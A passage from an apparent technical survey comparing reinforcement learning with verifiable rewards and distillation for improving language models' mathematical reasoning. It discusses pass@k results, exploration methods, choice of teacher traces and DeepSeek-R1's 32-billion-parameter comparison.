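| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
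| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On held-out problems, accuracy rose by about three points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by more than four. Most of the gain in training accuracy after step 150 therefore came from fitting the 2,000 training problems more closely. This overfitting may have caused some of the drop in pass@256, and a larger training set might have reduced it.

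At step 150, by contrast, the trained model was within a point of the base model's pass@256 on both sets of problems, and on MATH500 it scored 97.2% against the base model's 96.2%. The group got much the same result with five other algorithms. So the evidence that RLVR made hardly any new problems solvable is stronger than the evidence that it makes models worse at large k, at least for short runs.

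If a shortage of successes is the cause, larger groups should help. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, going from eight attempts to 32 raises the share of mixed groups from 7.7% to 28%. At a 0.1% success rate, though, only about 3% of groups of 32 contain a success. Yue's team tried larger groups, and pass@k at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This was a weak test, however, because the team ran out of compute and stopped after 220 steps, before accuracy had levelled off.

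The gains that Kim and colleagues measured at each difficulty level follow the weights in the first table quite closely. The gains were near zero on problems that the base model had solved at most four times in 256 attempts, 24.7 points on those it had solved 17 to 64 times, and 36.6 points on those it had solved 65 to 128 times.

Kim's group also tracked individual MATH500 problems. Of the 78 that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, 83% moved into the top range (129 or more) and only one fell to a lower range. Of the 18 it had solved one to four times, 11 stayed in that range and three dropped to zero. The group interprets this as a sign that RLVR sacrifices accuracy on the hardest problems to improve it on easier ones.

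Chance could explain those three, though. A problem with a true success rate of one in 256 has a 37% chance of showing no success in a fresh batch of 256 attempts, and a problem with a rate of four in 256 has a 2% chance. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, two or three would drop to zero without any training. Pass@256 on MATH500 went from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one problem. The data are much stronger evidence that RLVR fails to improve performance on rarely solved problems than that it makes performance on them worse.

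### Less variety or less ability

RLVR usually makes a model's output less varied, which can lower pass@k at large k even when the model has learned something new. Suppose training taught a model a sound method for a problem it had never solved, but also made it commit to a single approach on every other problem. It would no longer solve some problems it used to solve by trying many approaches, so its pass@256 could fall.

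Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, as measured by *entropy*, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. On AMC23, the trained model had an entropy of 0.22 at the usual temperature of 0.6, and they had to raise the temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's 0.47. At 0.9, the trained model did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model. They conclude that lower entropy explains part of the narrowing but not all.

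This only partly answers the objection, because two models can have the same average entropy and differ greatly in the number of approaches they try. The base model might be uncertain mainly at the points where it chooses a method. Raising the temperature adds randomness everywhere, including in the middle of a calculation, where it can only cause mistakes.

The experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by counting gains and losses separately. The comparison with distillation depends on whether problems with no successes became solvable, and a net pass@k score may not show this. On Yue's AIME list, the trained model solved no problems that the base model hadn't. The programming list had one gain and four losses.

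### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues dispute the general conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning does make new problems solvable if it runs for long enough. Their recipe combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, and covers a wide range of tasks. They report gains even on tasks where the starting model failed however often they sampled it. DeepSeek-AI had already distilled that starting model from R1, so the result doesn't show that a raw base model would benefit similarly. But it does make a short, failed run poor evidence that reinforcement learning can't work.

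The number of steps is a poor measure of how long a run was, because runs differ in how many attempts they use per step. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, ran DAPO for 300 steps and then for 1,200 to see whether longer training would help. With four problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, the longer run used 76,800 attempts. Yue's run used about 460,000 in 450 steps.

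The smaller run nevertheless did better at large k, raising Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks from 73.8% to 76.2%, compared with 74.6% for the 300-step run. This may be because Punjwani and Goldblum drew their problems without replacement from a pool of 17,000, while Yue's group went through the same 2,000 about 29 times. The starting models also differ, since Qwen3-1.7B had learned from larger Qwen3 models. An informative run therefore needs enough different problems as well as enough attempts at each.

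### Helping the model find its first successes

A more direct test for exploration failure is to train the same network with reinforcement learning but help it reach correct solutions. If the model then learns to solve the problems unaided, its capacity was not the obstacle. This test is a useful third arm of the experiment, between ordinary RLVR and distillation. However, the published methods change more than exploration, and what we can conclude from a success depends on the kind of help the model got.

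Qu and colleagues collected 256 hard problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. They allowed such long answers because a tighter limit makes easy problems look hard, and a model can often learn to solve those by shortening its reasoning, without discovering anything new. When they sampled the model on the 256 problems again, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded. This is the selection effect described in the previous section. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the model could already solve many of the problems in the set, though rarely.

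Those rare successes were enough for plain GRPO to make progress. With groups of eight, about ten groups in each pass through the set would contain a success at first. After training on the hard problems alone, the model succeeded in 13.6% of attempts. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-7B collapsed when they trained it on hard problems, but it was a much weaker model to begin with.

Qu's group first tried the usual ways to encourage exploration. They added an entropy bonus, and they loosened the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare correct attempt. Each change made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training directly for pass@k didn't help either, because it also has nothing to reward when every attempt fails.

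Adding easier problems to the training set lowered accuracy on the hard ones. That accuracy reached 13.6% without easier problems, 8.2% with 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, and 2.2% with 1,000 easy problems. The proposed explanation is *ray interference*, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. In a small experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related one did less harm. A run on a mixed training set can therefore fail on hard problems when a run on those problems alone would not.

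Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) puts the opening of a human-written solution into the prompt and tells the model to continue from there. Its developers try openings of several lengths and keep the shortest from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts include this help, and the other half present the same problems without it. GRPO updates the model only on the text it writes itself, and the model gets no help during testing.

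| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |
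| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the opening plus the model's own correct completion | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

The model trained on the hard set, so those scores could partly reflect memorised answers. HMMT, a difficult contest for secondary-school students, is a better test of whether the model learned anything general, and POPE beat plain GRPO there too. When the training set contained only hard problems, POPE's accuracy advantage was only about two points. The advantage was much larger at 16 attempts and when the training set also included easy problems.

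A further experiment suggests how the help carries over to unaided attempts. Qu and colleagues changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating or rephrasing any of the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with help but fewer without it. Their explanation is that a model normally restates the partial solution in its own words, which brings it close to points it might reach unaided. Training reinforces those words along with the rest of a correct attempt.

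This also means POPE changes more than exploration. The human solution may contain an idea the model would never have had, and the model can restate that idea and learn it. When POPE succeeds, it shows that the network can solve the problem after suitable training, which is what the experiment was designed to test, but not that the base model already had everything it needed. Qu's group expects that a partial solution may not be enough for still harder problems, where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

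Fine-tuning a model first doesn't necessarily make reinforcement learning go better, as the last two rows of the table show. Qu and colleagues also ran GRPO on a model fine-tuned on openings followed by the model's own correct completions. Its entropy collapsed and stayed low, and it solved practically no more hard problems than the model trained with GRPO without fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning had narrowed the model to a few ways of proceeding, so its attempts were too similar to produce anything new. Stopping the fine-tuning early doesn't necessarily help, since they found that it could leave the model with high entropy and unable to write reliably in either its old style or the new one.

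If RLVR fails after a supervised warm start, the warm start may thus have caused the failure by limiting exploration. However, the poor scores after fine-tuning on full human solutions are only weak evidence against distillation from a reasoning model, because human solutions are written for other people and look very different from a reasoning model's long traces.

Cai and colleagues use a teacher only for problems near the limit of what the model can solve. They draw 256 attempts at each training problem, repeat this with three random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts it takes to reach the first success. The teacher then writes traces for between 20 and 43 problems that the model either solves only after more than 32 attempts or doesn't solve in 256. They fine-tune the model on these traces, run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and start again by sampling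 the new model, for three rounds in total.

They tried this on five models of seven or eight billion parameters. The new procedure raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, averaged over the models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on both AIME 2025 and MATH500. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After training with the new procedure, the models solved 226 of these. The final total of 350 unsolved cases implies that they also failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

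Some of the baseline scores look much too low. One of the five models is an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek-AI distilled from a later version of R1. In Cai's tests, it solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. DeepSeek-AI's distilled Llama model of the same size had solved 50.4% in one attempt. A likely cause is that the tests cut off many of the Qwen3 model's long answers or failed to parse them. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit or to put the answer in the expected format. The paper also gives two accuracies for its trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

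Even if the gains are sound, they are hard to attribute to exploration alone, because this method trains the model directly on a teacher's text. The comparison covers the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full procedure. Separating the effect of exploration from that of the teacher's text would also require a model fine-tuned on the same few traces without reinforcement learning. Success here is good evidence of capacity, as it is for POPE, but the result is partly about distillation.

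**A separate explorer.** Punjwani and Goldblum do without outside solutions altogether. They make two copies of the same starting model and train one of them, the explorer, to find unusual solutions. Its reward for an attempt $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau)=r_{\text{correct}}(\tau)+\lambda\,r_{\text{novelty}}(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau\text{ is correct}]+r_{\text{overlong}}(\tau)$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is +1 or −1, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus, and the last term penalises answers that come close to the length limit. To measure novelty, they train a small network to predict the output of another, fixed network from the explorer's internal activations. The prediction is poor for kinds of text that the small network has rarely met, so a large error earns a large bonus.

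They discard the explorer's wrong, overlong and repetitive attempts and keep the shortest remaining attempt for each problem. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on at most 500 of these and train it with ordinary DAPO, without the novelty bonus. The explorer can therefore get worse at other tasks without making the student worse at them. When they instead added the bonus to ordinary DAPO, the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following fell below where they started.

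For the main comparison, they gave each method 300 reinforcement learning updates, which the new method divides into 200 for exploration and 100 for the student. The figures are averages for Qwen3-1.7B on the five benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
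| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Separate explorer, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did no harm here, unlike in Qu's experiment. The student's entropy generally rose from round to round along with its accuracy, so a warm start doesn't always reduce exploration. The traces came from models trained for variety, and the student learned from at most 500 of them at a time, for two passes instead of three. Any of these differences might explain the better result. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, because without the reinforcement learning that followed, the student scored slightly below DAPO on AIME 2024.

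Every trace comes from a copy of the starting model, so this method comes closer than the others to changing only exploration. Its gains show that ordinary DAPO left some of the network's capacity unused, and that the model could find the missing solutions by itself, given only the correct answers to check against. They don't show where the underlying ability came from, since the Qwen3 models had learned from larger ones before the experiment began. The method also doesn't solve the problem of all-failed groups. The explorer gets its novelty bonus only for correct answers, so if every attempt at a problem fails, no bonus guides it towards a solution. It can learn to solve such problems only if what it learns on others carries over to them.

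## Choosing the teacher and the traces

Training on a teacher's traces avoids the problem of all-failed groups, but the student can learn only what the traces contain, and only if it can follow them. With the wrong teacher or traces, a capable student may keep failing new problems, just as an incapable one would.

### The usual procedure

In *Sequential Beats Joint*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure. They drew 20,000 questions at random from DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers, and sampled four responses to each from the teacher, Qwen3-8B. They discarded responses that had a wrong final answer or more than 8,192 tokens, then randomly kept one of the remaining responses to each question. They fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the resulting 15,544 traces for one epoch (one pass through the data). The student's average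 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 16.2% to 25.4%, compared with 50.1% for the teacher.

The questions should include some that the student fails, because otherwise the traces may never use the technique it lacks. They should also be varied. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on a larger model's traces for synthetic physics problems. Its scores rose on every test, but mostly on synthetic problems like those it had trained on. Reinforcement learning on the same questions helped more than fine-tuning did with problems adapted from textbooks and research papers. The student had already learned from R1, so this wasn't a test of a base model, but it suggests that an experimenter who trains on a narrow set of questions and tests on a different kind could easily underestimate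 what a student can learn.

The number of samples per question determines how many hard questions stay in the training set. If the teacher solves a question 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct trace is 19% with four samples, 79% with 30 and over 99% with 128. With four samples, most questions this hard drop out, and the student may then fail hard problems because it has seen few solutions to them.

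Keeping only traces with correct answers is easy and removes most bad ones, though a correct answer can still follow from unsound reasoning. The choice among correct traces also matters. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B as the teacher on 919 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on correct traces from 30 attempts per problem raised its average on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 49.3%. Fine-tuning it instead on traces selected with handcrafted rules modelled on LIMO, an earlier method, lowered the average to 35.2%. Someone who had tried only the LIMO-style rules might have concluded that the student couldn't learn from this teacher.

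There is no standard length for the fine-tuning. *Sequential Beats Joint* used one epoch and *HEAL* used five. A simple check is to hold back some traces and track the student's loss on them. If that loss is still falling when training stops, the run was too short for a poor result to count as a failure. A second check is to test the student on its training questions. If it can't solve those, it hasn't absorbed the traces, and its score on new problems is weak evidence of whether the reasoning would generalise.

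### Why a stronger teacher can teach worse

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models for two epochs on traces for the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They made two comparisons. One was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often reconsiders its steps, and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The scores are average percentages on five mathematics benchmarks:

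| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
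| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short traces worked better for all five students with three billion parameters or fewer, and long traces worked better for all five larger ones. Teacher size had a weaker effect. The small teacher was better only for the three smallest students, and its advantage for one of them was less than a point.

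Some of the gaps are also unreliable because each model answered each question only once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-3B solved one problem after training on long traces and three after training on short ones. This two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 points of the model's 3.1-point gap.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the limited capacity of small models, but some of their results suggest that this isn't a fixed limit. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on one part long traces to four parts short ones, it averaged 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone, so it could learn something from long traces when they were a minority. The gap between long and short traces was also much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size, which points to missing knowledge as part of the problem.

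Very small models can learn from long traces under other conditions. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek-AI had distilled from R1, averaged 19.2% on AIME 2024. The 3-billion-parameter student with long traces had solved one problem in 30. DeepSeek-AI's model started from a version specialised in mathematics and learned from far more traces, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. But a strict size limit is unlikely to explain the student's low score.

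The gap between long and short traces was generally larger for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. This experiment starts from a small base model, so an experimenter who tries only long traces from a strong reasoning model is choosing the combination most likely to fail.

*Scaling laws* offer a more general account of why the best teacher may not be the strongest. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) fits the following formula to a collection of training runs:

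$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and the teacher's losses in predicting text, so lower is better. $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach if trained without a teacher. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

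With positive constants, a better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, which is the distance between student and teacher. The trade-off is easier to see if we treat the bracket in the middle as constant and write $K$ for everything in the second term except $1/L_T^{c_0}$:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{K}{L_T^{c_0}},\qquad\text{which is lowest when } L_T^{\,c_0+1}=c_0K$$

A smaller student or less training makes $K$ larger, so the best teacher is a weaker model, with a higher loss. This matches the direction of the results for the smallest students in the table. However, the law is about how well a student predicts text, which could improve without the student solving more problems.

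Teachers with nearly the same accuracy can also produce students with different accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and penalised one of them for long answers. The two teachers averaged 58.98% and 58.92% on ten mathematics benchmarks, and the penalised one wrote answers about 14% shorter. Each teacher was then used to train Qwen3-4B, which started at 46.33%. The student reached 58.96% with the unpenalised teacher and 56.88% with the penalised one. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 57.40%, so using the penalised teacher was no better and possibly slightly worse.

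On HMMT 2025, the terse teacher scored higher than the ordinary one (28.2% against 25.6%), but its student scored lower (24.6% against 28.9%). The paper suggests that a larger model can skip steps that a smaller one still needs to write out. However, the student in this experiment generated its own attempts and was given no traces from either teacher. For each correct attempt, training gave more weight to tokens that were more probable under the teacher. The result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning on terse traces.

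This result also seems to contradict the finding that small students do better with short traces. But QwQ's long traces contain a lot of reconsideration and backtracking, whereas the terse teacher had learned to compress ordinary reasoning. A trace can be hard to learn from because it backtracks too much or because it omits too many steps, and the number of tokens doesn't distinguish the two.

### Rewriting and repairing traces

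Human solutions often leave out steps that a reader can fill in. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* describes a way to turn such solutions into traces that suit the student. An untrained copy of the student reads the expert solution and writes a more detailed version in its own style.

Reasoning models are harder to use this way. When given the solution, they tend to refer to it and correct themselves less often. The method therefore has two copies of the model write the trace together. One copy proposes each token without access to the solution. The other copy is given the solution and accepts the proposed token if it assigns that token a probability above a threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes its own token.

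The rewritten traces have a different fault. Because the model is given the full solution, it sometimes forces a calculation to produce the expected result. To discourage this, the researchers give another copy of the model only a list of intermediate results, which makes it prone to jumping from one to the next. Training then moves the student's predictions towards those of the copy given the full solution and away from the copy given only the results.

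Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 417 problems that it had repeatedly failed raised its pass@k on three sets of competition problems, whereas GRPO on the same problems lowered it. The experts were people, but a larger model's traces could have similar gaps.

A teacher's traces can also fall short because the teacher can't solve the hardest problems. *HEAL* reports that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of AIME 2025 problems. Ordinary filtering would drop those problems, so the student would see only problems the teacher can solve unaided.

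*HEAL* gets around this by giving the teacher the correct answer. For problems that the teacher solved at most once in 30 attempts, a program takes failed traces and finds the step in the first third where the teacher's uncertainty rises most sharply. The teacher then continues from just before that step, with the answer as a hint. The result may be a genuine solution or an argument invented to fit the answer, so the program computes a score for each step $s_t$:

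$$R_t=\frac{\text{PPL}(s_t\,|\,q,s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a\,|\,q,s_{\le t})+\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity. The denominator is a small constant plus the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer $a$ to question $q$ after that step, which measures how uncertain the teacher still is about the answer. A step with perplexity 1.5 that leaves an uncertainty of 2 scores about 0.75. A surprising step with perplexity 6 that leaves an uncertainty of only 0.1 seems to jump to the answer, and it scores about 55. The researchers ranked traces by their highest-scoring step and discarded the top 20%.

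They trained the student on unaided solutions before adding hinted ones and finally repaired ones. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Traces | AIME 2025 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 25.1% |
| Correct ones from 30 attempts per problem | 19.0% | 35.2% |
| Correct ones from 128 attempts per problem | 21.5% | 36.4% |
| Unaided traces, same sampling budget as HEAL | 19.8% | 36.5% |
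| HEAL | 33.3% | 42.6% |

Sampling the teacher more often helped only slightly, but HEAL raised the student's AIME score well above what it reached with any set of traces the teacher produced unaided. An experimenter who stopped at 128 teacher attempts would have measured the student's ability at 21.5%, when the same model could reach at least 33.3%.

The gains in the average are harder to interpret because the average includes GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. The base model scored 8.1% on GPQA and the HEAL student 20.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that improvement probably came from the student giving a readable answer more often.

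The order of training can matter a lot. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 54.0% on AIME 2024 with the full method but only 43.3% when the researchers mixed the same traces together from the start. It scored 50.2% when repairs started at random steps instead of the most uncertain one, so finding that step contributed less than the order did.

### Letting the student write the text

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores every token. The usual loss, as *Sequential Beats Joint* gives it, compares the two models' probabilities:

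$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}$$

Fine-tuning on traces trains the student to continue the teacher's text, but at test time the student has to continue its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation trains the student on text it generates itself. The teacher scores the student's tokens whether or not the answer is correct, so unlike RLVR, this method gives feedback even when every attempt fails.

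This can help a great deal. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver has to work out which of six people always lie and which always tell the truth. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 0.4% of them on a single attempt, GRPO raised this to 28.1%, and on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B raised it to 50.5%. The base model scored below the 1.6% expected from guessing one of the 64 possible answers, so it probably often failed to give a complete answer in the required format. Part of the gain may come from learning the format.

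The student levelled off just below the teacher's 56.6%. When the researchers switched from distillation to GRPO, the student reached 92.6%. A plateau during distillation may therefore reflect the teacher's limits rather than the student's.

On-policy distillation still depends on what the student samples. Suppose a solution needs a token to which the student gives probability $p=10^{-6}$ and the teacher gives $q=0.9$, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the expected push on that token's score is

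$$\text{fine-tuning on traces: } q-p\approx 0.9$$

$$\text{on-policy: } p\left(\log\frac{q}{p}+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\right)\approx 10^{-6}\,(13.7+2.3)=0.000016$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average log-ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at that position. Fine-tuning on traces pushes the token up more than 50,000 times as hard. It also puts the student in the right place to use the token, whereas on-policy training has to wait until the student gets there by itself. An on-policy run can therefore fail for much the same reason as RLVR, and it mainly tests what the student can learn from feedback on its own attempts. Fine-tuning on traces is the better test of whether the network can learn reasoning that it never samples.

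*Sequential Beats Joint* compares the two methods as preparation for GRPO, again with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The scores are averages over the four mathematics benchmarks:

| Preparation | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@32 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO | Pass@32 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 51.6% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 25.4% | 56.6% | 26.1% | 54.1% |
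| On-policy distillation | 30.3% | 51.3% | 31.8% | 58.5% |

On-policy distillation was better preparation for GRPO than fine-tuning on traces, and GRPO after fine-tuning on traces was less accurate than GRPO alone. This fits an earlier finding by Qu's group that fine-tuning can hamper later exploration. Before GRPO, however, only fine-tuning on traces had raised pass@32, which is the more relevant measure of whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

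That lead is not very secure, because it comes from eight problems on three small contests, and the on-policy student was ahead on MATH-500. These on-policy scores also come from halfway through the available training steps. After all the steps, on-policy distillation reached 55.9% at pass@32, close to the 56.6% from traces. The fine-tuned student made only one pass through its data, so it might also have improved with longer training.

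The choice of teacher also matters for on-policy distillation. Wang and colleagues applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from R1. The student's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 35.3% with the ordinary Qwen3-8B as teacher, and to 38.8% with a seven-billion-parameter Nemotron model, although the Nemotron model was itself slightly less accurate than Qwen3-8B.

### When a failure counts against the network

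In the experiments above, the choice of correct traces determined whether the same network improved or got worse, and the order of the traces raised or lowered its score by ten points. One failed distillation run is therefore very weak evidence that a network can't learn to reason. Repeating the run with another random seed would add little, because the traces might still be unsuitable.

A more convincing attempt would use at least one teacher close to the student in size and style, as well as a much stronger one. It would include long, short and mixed traces, with enough of them solving problems that the student fails. Training should continue until the loss on held-out traces stops falling, and the tests should allow the student enough tokens to finish its answers. A negative result is evidence that the student lacks capacity only after several teachers, trace styles and training lengths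 have failed.

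## Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model

Once a distilled student has improved, the experimenter can compare it with a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. Published comparisons differ on which method gives higher accuracy, partly because their teachers and tests were very different.

### DeepSeek-AI's 32-billion-parameter test

The best-known comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek-AI first released in January 2025. The company trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the run drew over five million attempts. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 samples from R1. It also listed QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model, for reference:

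| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 47.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 41.9% |

GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

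DeepSeek-AI concluded that distilling a powerful model into a smaller one works very well, whereas a small model trained with reinforcement learning on this scale needs enormous computing power and may still not perform as well as a distilled one. But it also concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning for someone who already has the teacher. R1-Zero, the first model in the project that led to R1, trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, starting from a base with 671 billion parameters. The distilled model benefited from successes that reinforcement learning had found in a much larger model.

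The two copies also differed in more than who wrote the solutions:

| | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mathematics, programming and science | Also logic, creative writing, role-play and general questions |
| Text behind the updates | Over 5 million of the model's own attempts, right and wrong | 800,000 curated samples, each used two or three times |
| Updates | Over 10,000, with 512 attempts in each | About 25,000 to 37,500, with 64 samples in each |
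| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.00006 at first, falling to a tenth of that |

The choice of training questions may matter most. If R1's samples covered more kinds of programming problem than the reinforcement learning run did, some of the distilled model's 17-point lead on LiveCodeBench came from that wider coverage, and the model trained with reinforcement learning might have done better if it had trained on the same questions.

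The test also doesn't show whether distillation made more problems solvable, because it has no pass@k scores. The majority-vote scores do set a minimum for pass@64, since at least one attempt must be correct if the most common of 64 answers is correct. The distilled copy could therefore solve at least 25 of the 30 AIME problems within 64 attempts, and the other copy at least 18. The second number could be much higher, because a model may find the correct answer a few times but give a particular wrong answer more often.

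### A student with 920 traces

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, repeated the comparison with far less data. ("Zero-RL" is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.) They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions for five epochs. R1 got 85.4% of the problems right, and the researchers kept the roughly 134 wrong solutions in the training data. They chose the base model because earlier experiments with small trace sets had used an instruction-tuned Qwen model that had probably already undergone reinforcement learning.

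They compared this student with three public models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model: DAPO-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ) and Zeng and colleagues' SimpleRL-32B.

| | Distilled | DAPO | ORZ | SimpleRL | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | – |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 61.2% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 27.3% | 16.8% |
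| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 82.7% | 71.3% | 65.9% | 48.7% | 46.9% |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 50.0% | 32.9% | 33.3% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@8 | 74.7% | 51.7% | 53.4% | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| HMMT 2025, accuracy | 34.6% | 13.8% | 20.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| HMMT 2025, pass@8 | 65.0% | 28.3% | 38.3% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 34.9% |
| MATH500 | 93.8% | 68.0% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 70.1% |

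Another table in the paper gives the student's AIME 2025 accuracy as 52.9%, but either figure is well above the other models' scores. The student led by at least 13 points on both 2025 contests, which took place after Qwen2.5 was released, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the lead. On MATH500, the student was only three points ahead of ORZ.

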